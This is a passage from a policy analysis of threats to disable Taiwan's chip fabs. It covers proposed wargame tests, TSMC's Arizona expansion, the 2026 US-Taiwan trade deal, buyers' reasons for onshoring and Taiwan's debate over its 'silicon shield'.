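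The researchers would record whether and when China invaded Taiwan, blockaded it or bombed the fabs. They would also record whether China's first troops went to the fabs, and how much the other teams spent on building new ones. Counting only invasions could be misleading, because a threat to disable the fabs might make invasions rarer but earlier, or lead China to blockade Taiwan instead.

Such a test would need about 210 games, nearly five times as many as Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran in four years. This assumes that China would invade in a third of games without a threat, about as often as in the recent games of Intelligence Rising, and in a sixth of games with one. Researchers would then need about 105 games of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing whether the threat works less well when American AI depends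 heavily on Taiwan would take several hundred more games.

A cheaper method would be a decision game, in which people read a scenario and answer questions about what they would do. Each game takes only one or two hours, and researchers can run it online. Because players would not react to each other's moves, this method could test whether a threat deters an invasion but not whether two frightened sides push each other into acting early. AI agents could play thousands of full games, but researchers would first have to show that the agents make decisions about war as people do.

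The players would still be standing in for Xi Jinping and his generals, and might misjudge how much Beijing cares about chips. But if similar people played both versions, many of their mistakes would affect both. The difference in the number of invasions between the versions would then be more reliable than the number in either.

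## Fab construction outside Taiwan

If denial threats worried chip buyers, spending on fabs outside Taiwan should have grown after the threats began, and someone should have cited the threats as a reason. Most of the money announced since 2020 has not yet been spent, and a company can cancel a planned fab much more easily than abandon one it has already equipped.

### What TSMC has built in Arizona

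TSMC announced its first advanced American fab, in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 as a $12 billion project. It now puts the total at $265 billion. Its existing plans cover six fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, and in July 2026 it announced that it would build more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in all. Trump gave the total as $365 billion at the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, and TSMC corrected him, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

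The table combines TSMC's targets with dates from Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

| Arizona fab | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| 2 | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025, tools due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| 3 | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Tools due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
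| 4 | Not given | Site preparation in July 2026 | No date |
| 5 | Not given | Construction began in December 2026 | No date |

TSMC's first Arizona fab has yields, the share of chips that work, comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*, and Chen reports that it is contributing to profits. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, though one phone or tablet can contain several. TSMC (2022) promised 3-nanometer production at the second fab in 2026 and later moved the date to 2028. In January 2026 the company brought it forward to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked for the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

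Packaging is further behind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, celebrated the company's first US-made AI chip in Phoenix in October 2025, but the chip still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, as Mickle points out. TSMC started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported that two plants would open by 2028.

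The $265 billion pledged for Arizona would also be hard for TSMC to spend quickly. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) put the company's worldwide spending on plants and equipment in 2026 at up to $64 billion. The pledge equals more than four years of spending at that rate.

Taiwan's government has an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced technology on the island first, according to Mickle. TSMC began making 3-nanometer chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before its target for Arizona. The rule seems to delay technology exports more than it prevents them. TrendForce summarized a Taiwanese report that Arizona would get processes from 2 to 1.6 nanometers while 1.4-nanometer production stayed centered in Taiwan. TSMC now says it eventually expects to run its 1.4-nanometer process in Arizona, though it gives no date, and the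 chip designer AMD has said it will use that process there. But as long as the rule holds, the fabs that a captor would most want and that American AI companies would most miss will be in Taiwan.

### Other American projects

The CHIPS Act provided about $50 billion in subsidies. Mickle reports that Intel promised up to $100 billion for a site in Ohio and Samsung pledged $45 billion for two fabs in Taylor, Texas. But neither had customers for the new plants, and the government cut their grants by a combined $2.3 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration took a 10 percent stake in Intel in return for $8.9 billion the company had been due under the act. Samsung's Taylor site found its first customer that July, when Tesla agreed to have chips made there.

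In August 2026, Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX announced Terafab, a chip complex in Grimes County, Texas. It would be the largest building in the world, according to ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026). Yu's *Inside Terafab* (2026) reports that it is meant to secure computing power for Tesla, SpaceX and Musk's AI company xAI. The companies plan to spend $16.8 billion at first. That might not pay for one leading-edge fab, since TSMC's first three Arizona fabs were a $65 billion project, or nearly $22 billion each. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) thought the project would take five to ten years.

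### The 2026 trade deal

On January 15, 2026, the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal that ties tariffs to factory building. According to Thompson Hine's *U.S. and Taiwan Sign Agreement on Trade* (2026), Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will guarantee another $250 billion in credit to help them invest there. In return, the United States caps its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. The deal sets no deadline for the first $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan.

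The chip terms reward companies that build in America. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab there, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the special tariff on semiconductors. After the fab opens, the quota drops to 1.5 times its capacity. If the company then sold Americans the fab's full output and its full quota of imports, it would make 40 percent of those chips in the United States (1 of every 2.5). Perhaps by coincidence, this matches the administration's goal of meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of Trump's term, as described in Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

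Officials have also stated the goal in ways that are much harder to meet. Mickle reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wants 40 percent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing moved to the United States. Taiwan called a shift of that size "impossible".

### Japan, Europe and China

TSMC has also expanded in Japan and Germany because clients wanted to diversify their supply, according to Fortune (2023). It opened its first Japanese fab, in Kumamoto, in February 2024 and began building one in Dresden that August. Both governments paid part of the cost. TSMC designed both plants for processes between 12 and 28 nanometers, which suit chips for cars and industrial equipment, so neither plant could replace Taiwan's production of AI chips. Japan is also funding Rapidus, a new company that set out to make 2-nanometer chips by 2027. Intel cancelled its planned German fabs, Europe's most ambitious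 project, in 2025.

China began subsidizing its chip industry long before anyone proposed disabling Taiwan's fabs. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and raised a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. The National Interest's *The ‘Silicon Shield’ Is a Danger to Taiwan and America* says China's share of the chip industry has grown from 3 to 9 percent in recent years. China is building fabs because it wants to be self-sufficient and, since 2022, because of American export controls. Threats to disable Taiwan's fabs probably add little to these motives.

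### Whether denial threats caused any of it

The growth of TSMC's Arizona pledge follows American subsidies and tariffs much more closely than it follows talk of destroying the fabs.

| Date | Total pledge | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | Pressure from the first Trump administration |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | The CHIPS Act became law in August |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | TSMC won a CHIPS Act grant |
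| March 2025 | $165 billion | Trump threatened tariffs on chips |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | The trade deal, and a shortage of AI chips |

The first pledge came more than a year before *Broken Nest*. Talk of destroying the fabs peaked in 2023, when O'Brien and Moulton made their remarks, but the pledge grew by only $25 billion in the two years after O'Brien's interview. Nearly four-fifths of the pledge's total growth came in March 2025 or later.

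According to Mickle's investigation, the directors of the CIA and national intelligence gave the heads of Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm a classified briefing in July 2023, two months after Moulton's remark. They warned that China's military spending could mean a move on Taiwan in 2027. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, later told officials that he slept "with one eye open", but the companies placed no significant new orders for American chips. A congressman's remark about blowing up the fabs is unlikely to have persuaded them if a classified warning of war did not.

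#### Why buyers did not pay for insurance

American-made chips cost over 25 percent more, executives told Mickle, and until recently they were made with older processes. A hypothetical example shows why a company might not pay the premium. Suppose a chip designer buys $100 of chips from Taiwan each year and makes $300 of profit on them, and the same chips from Arizona would cost $125. If there is a 3 percent chance each year of an invasion that stops the Taiwanese fabs for one year, the expected annual loss is 0.03 × $300 = $9, well below the extra $25.

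If the designer believed that someone would demolish the fabs and stop its supply for three years, the expected loss would be $27, and the Arizona chips would be worth buying. So a denial threat could in principle encourage onshoring, but only if it made buyers expect a much longer shutdown than an invasion would cause anyway. But if the threat deterred China enough to lower the yearly chance of invasion to 2 percent, the expected loss would drop to $18, and the designer would keep buying chips made in Taiwan.

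Bill Wiseman of McKinsey told Mickle that executives do nothing because they reason that if they are ruined, everyone else will be too. Thompson argues in Stratechery that it is hard to get companies to pay for insurance against geopolitical risks that may never materialize.

#### Tariffs, subsidies and demand

Tariffs seem to have moved more orders than grants or warnings did. Early in 2025, Trump told Huang that he planned to put tariffs on chips because making them in Taiwan was risky. Lutnick gave TSMC's C.C. Wei a choice between running Intel's fabs and building more of his own in the United States. Wei and Huang agreed that Nvidia would buy more chips from Arizona, which allowed TSMC to build more plants there. Within weeks, TSMC added $100 billion to its pledge. That September, Lutnick told chip executives that companies should buy half their chips from American plants or pay a 100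 percent tariff.

This account relies largely on unnamed people, and TSMC gives a different reason. Wei said in July 2026 that the latest $100 billion was to support "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. ABC News' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (2026) attributes the expansion to both AI demand and governments' worries about depending on Taiwan, and notes that construction began under Biden with help from the CHIPS Act.

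AI demand probably explains how much TSMC builds better than where it builds. Thompson notes that the company raised its investment sharply in 2021, during the pandemic chip shortage, but that its spending then stayed roughly flat and fell slightly in 2023 and 2024, even as the AI boom began. Spending rose 37 percent to $41 billion in 2025. TSMC could have put all the new fabs in Taiwan, where chips cost less to make, so demand alone doesn't explain why it chose Arizona. Subsidies, tariffs and some customers' wish for a second source help explain that choice.

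#### Who has mentioned destruction

Fear of war did affect some decisions. Three people familiar with Tesla's deal with Samsung told Mickle that Musk pursued it because he feared an attack on Taiwan. Bessent, the treasury secretary, came closest to naming destruction as a reason to build at home. At Davos he warned of both a blockade and the possibility that "that capacity were destroyed". Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent* reports that he linked the danger to Washington's efforts to move production to America. But he did not suggest that Taiwan or the United States would destroy the factories. Taiwan News reported that he has also compared reliance on Taiwan to the 1973 Arab oil embargo, which cut off supplies but did not destroy oil fields.

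No official or company appears to have said publicly that it was building a fab because Taiwan or its allies might disable the existing ones. Buyers who fear an invasion already have a reason to look for another supplier, so even if a threat to disable the fabs were well known, its effect on construction elsewhere would be hard to detect.

### How onshoring makes an American threat more believable

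Threats to disable Taiwan's fabs seem to have had little effect on construction elsewhere. However, new fabs in the United States could change those threats considerably, because the country would lose less by destroying Taiwan's fabs if it could make more of its own chips.

In the earlier race example, disabling the fabs on a warning was Washington's better choice if the chance of a real attack exceeded 73 percent. Suppose new factories elsewhere have halved the compute that America gets from Taiwan, from 90 units a year to 45:

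- If Washington disables the fabs, the US-to-Chinese compute ratio after three years is 5.1 instead of 3.2.
- If it waits and the warning was false, the ratio is 6.7, as before.
- If it waits and the attack is real, China has an even chance of capturing fabs that produce 46 units a year for the two countries. The average ratio is 3.4.

Disabling the fabs is now the better choice for Washington if the chance of a real attack exceeds about 49 percent. Beijing would have more reason to believe that Washington would act, which strengthens deterrence if China wants working fabs. But Washington would also act on weaker warnings, so it would be more likely to destroy the fabs by mistake. Taiwan's loss would not shrink, so Washington and Taipei would disagree more about when to give the order.

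Kumar writes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026) that policy circles now discuss the British attack on the French fleet in 1940 as a model for dealing with TSMC, the comparison O'Brien made in 2023. Britain could do without the French ships because it had a bigger navy of its own. The United States does not yet have a comparable chip supply of its own, which makes an American threat to destroy the fabs less believable now than it may be in the 2030s.

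### Whether the United States would still defend Taiwan

Martin and colleagues expected onshoring to leave Washington and its allies freer to help Taiwan. Otherwise, they argued in their RAND study, China might withstand the loss of the chips better and could act with less risk of interference, because the allies would want to limit the damage to their economies. Lutnick has used a similar argument to put pressure on Taipei, hinting that a refusal to move chip production could impede America's ability to defend the island, according to Power Systems Design's *Will America Tinker with Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"?*

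The opposing view is that Americans would care less about Taiwan if they no longer needed its chips. The Stimson Center reports that some prominent Americans say so openly. Moulton feared that Beijing would draw the same conclusion.

Which effect is stronger may depend on whether a war has started. Before a war, dependence on Taiwan's chips gives Washington a reason to promise protection, since deterring China would preserve the supply. Once fighting begins, the fabs will probably stop whether or not American forces come, so protecting the near-term chip supply is no longer a reason to fight. Dependence then mostly makes the war more expensive, as RAND argued.

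The effect of new American fabs also depends on why the United States values Taiwan. If it cares mainly about chips, then once it has its own fabs it could destroy Taiwan's and stay out of the war. If it cares about Taiwan's democracy or position in the Pacific, having its own fabs would make it easier to fight for them.

Goldstein worries that TSMC's American plants might pull the United States into a war by giving it a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and that the investment may come to look like a "large bribe" meant to secure American protection. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) welcomes the larger American interest, arguing that integrating Taiwanese production into the American economy would give Washington more reason to prevent disruption. This effect is plausible while the Arizona site depends on Taiwan for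 packaging and research, but it would weaken as the site became self-sufficient.

Recent American policy does not show whether the United States would support Taiwan less if it relied less on Taiwanese chips. Trump has held up the arms package for Taiwan while the Arizona site grew, but he has described the package as leverage over China, which is enough to explain the delay. The United States also still depends on Taiwan nearly as much as it did in 2020, so nobody has yet seen how it would act without that dependence.

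### Taiwan's dispute over its silicon shield

Many Taiwanese fear that moving fabs abroad will leave the island less safe. According to Asia Times, the phrase "silicon shield" goes back to a 2000 article in which the journalist Craig Addison argued that the United States would defend Taiwan militarily. In October 2025 Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, who led the trade talks with Washington, said her team would never agree to Lutnick's idea of splitting chip production evenly between the two countries. The Stimson Center says American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the shield.

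Beijing encourages these doubts. People's Daily Online's *U.S. pressure threatens Taiwan's chip industry* (2026) reports Trump's prediction that 40 to 60 percent of semiconductor production would be in the United States by the end of his term. The charge that Washington is taking the industry may be more persuasive than the claim that it plans to bomb the fabs, because American officials do want to move a large part of the industry.

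Others in Taiwan think the shield can survive. Ketagalan Media argues that Taiwan's leverage comes from what its companies can do, wherever their factories are. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that the United States is unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan despite the Arizona expansion (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). Kung has reason to reassure voters, because his government has just agreed to a large transfer of investment, but his claim is consistent with TSMC's plan for 13 new plants in Taiwan and with each new process reaching Arizona late.

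The dispute is partly about timing. Overseas fabs will do little to reduce the world's need for Taiwan in the next few years, and the newest chips will come from the island for longer than that. But a threat to abandon Taiwan can unsettle people well before anyone could carry it out, and the Stimson Center warns that such talk helps pro-Beijing politicians.

There is also an argument that Taiwan would be better off relying less on the shield. The National Interest article argues that Washington should reduce its reliance on Taiwan's foundries, partly because this would push Taipei to spend more on its own defense. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that it would be concerning if Taiwan underinvested in asymmetric defense, which uses weapons such as mobile missiles and drones to help a small force resist a large one. But he called Taiwan's role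 in AI irreplaceable for the foreseeable future and thought that factory permits might slow Taiwanese companies in the United States (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*).

### When the United States could do without Taiwan

| Source | Forecast or goal |
|---|---|
| Trump administration | At least 40 percent by January 2029, measured in several different ways |
| SEMI, a chip industry association | About 10 percent of the world's chip production in the United States in 2030, much as in 2020 |
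| Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025 | No meaningful American independence from Taiwan before 2030 |
| SIA and Boston Consulting Group, 2024 | 28 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nanometers in the United States in 2032 |
| Stimson Center | Decades before the United States could match Taiwan's advantages |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to. SEMI counts all chips, including the cheap ones that China and other countries are adding quickly, so the American share stays flat even though American capacity grows by half, whereas the SIA figure covers only advanced chips. The administration's target is the least plausible if it means moving 40 percent of Taiwan's capacity. Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build, so a fab begun in 2027 would barely be running by the end of Trump's term.

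Barrett (2022) wrote that the CHIPS Act could not insulate American supply chains from the loss of Taiwan but would help the country keep making the advanced chips that guide missiles. Military needs are small, so the United States could probably meet them years before it could supply its AI companies.

AI demand may grow faster than the new fabs can meet it. If American demand for advanced chips doubled between 2026 and 2029 and American plants supplied 40 percent of it by then, imports would still have to cover the other 60 percent, or 1.2 times everything Americans buy today. Losing Taiwan in 2029 would then deprive American companies of more chips than losing it now, even if the 40 percent target had been met on time. The period in which China could gain by cutting off those chips would therefore last longer than the construction record suggests.
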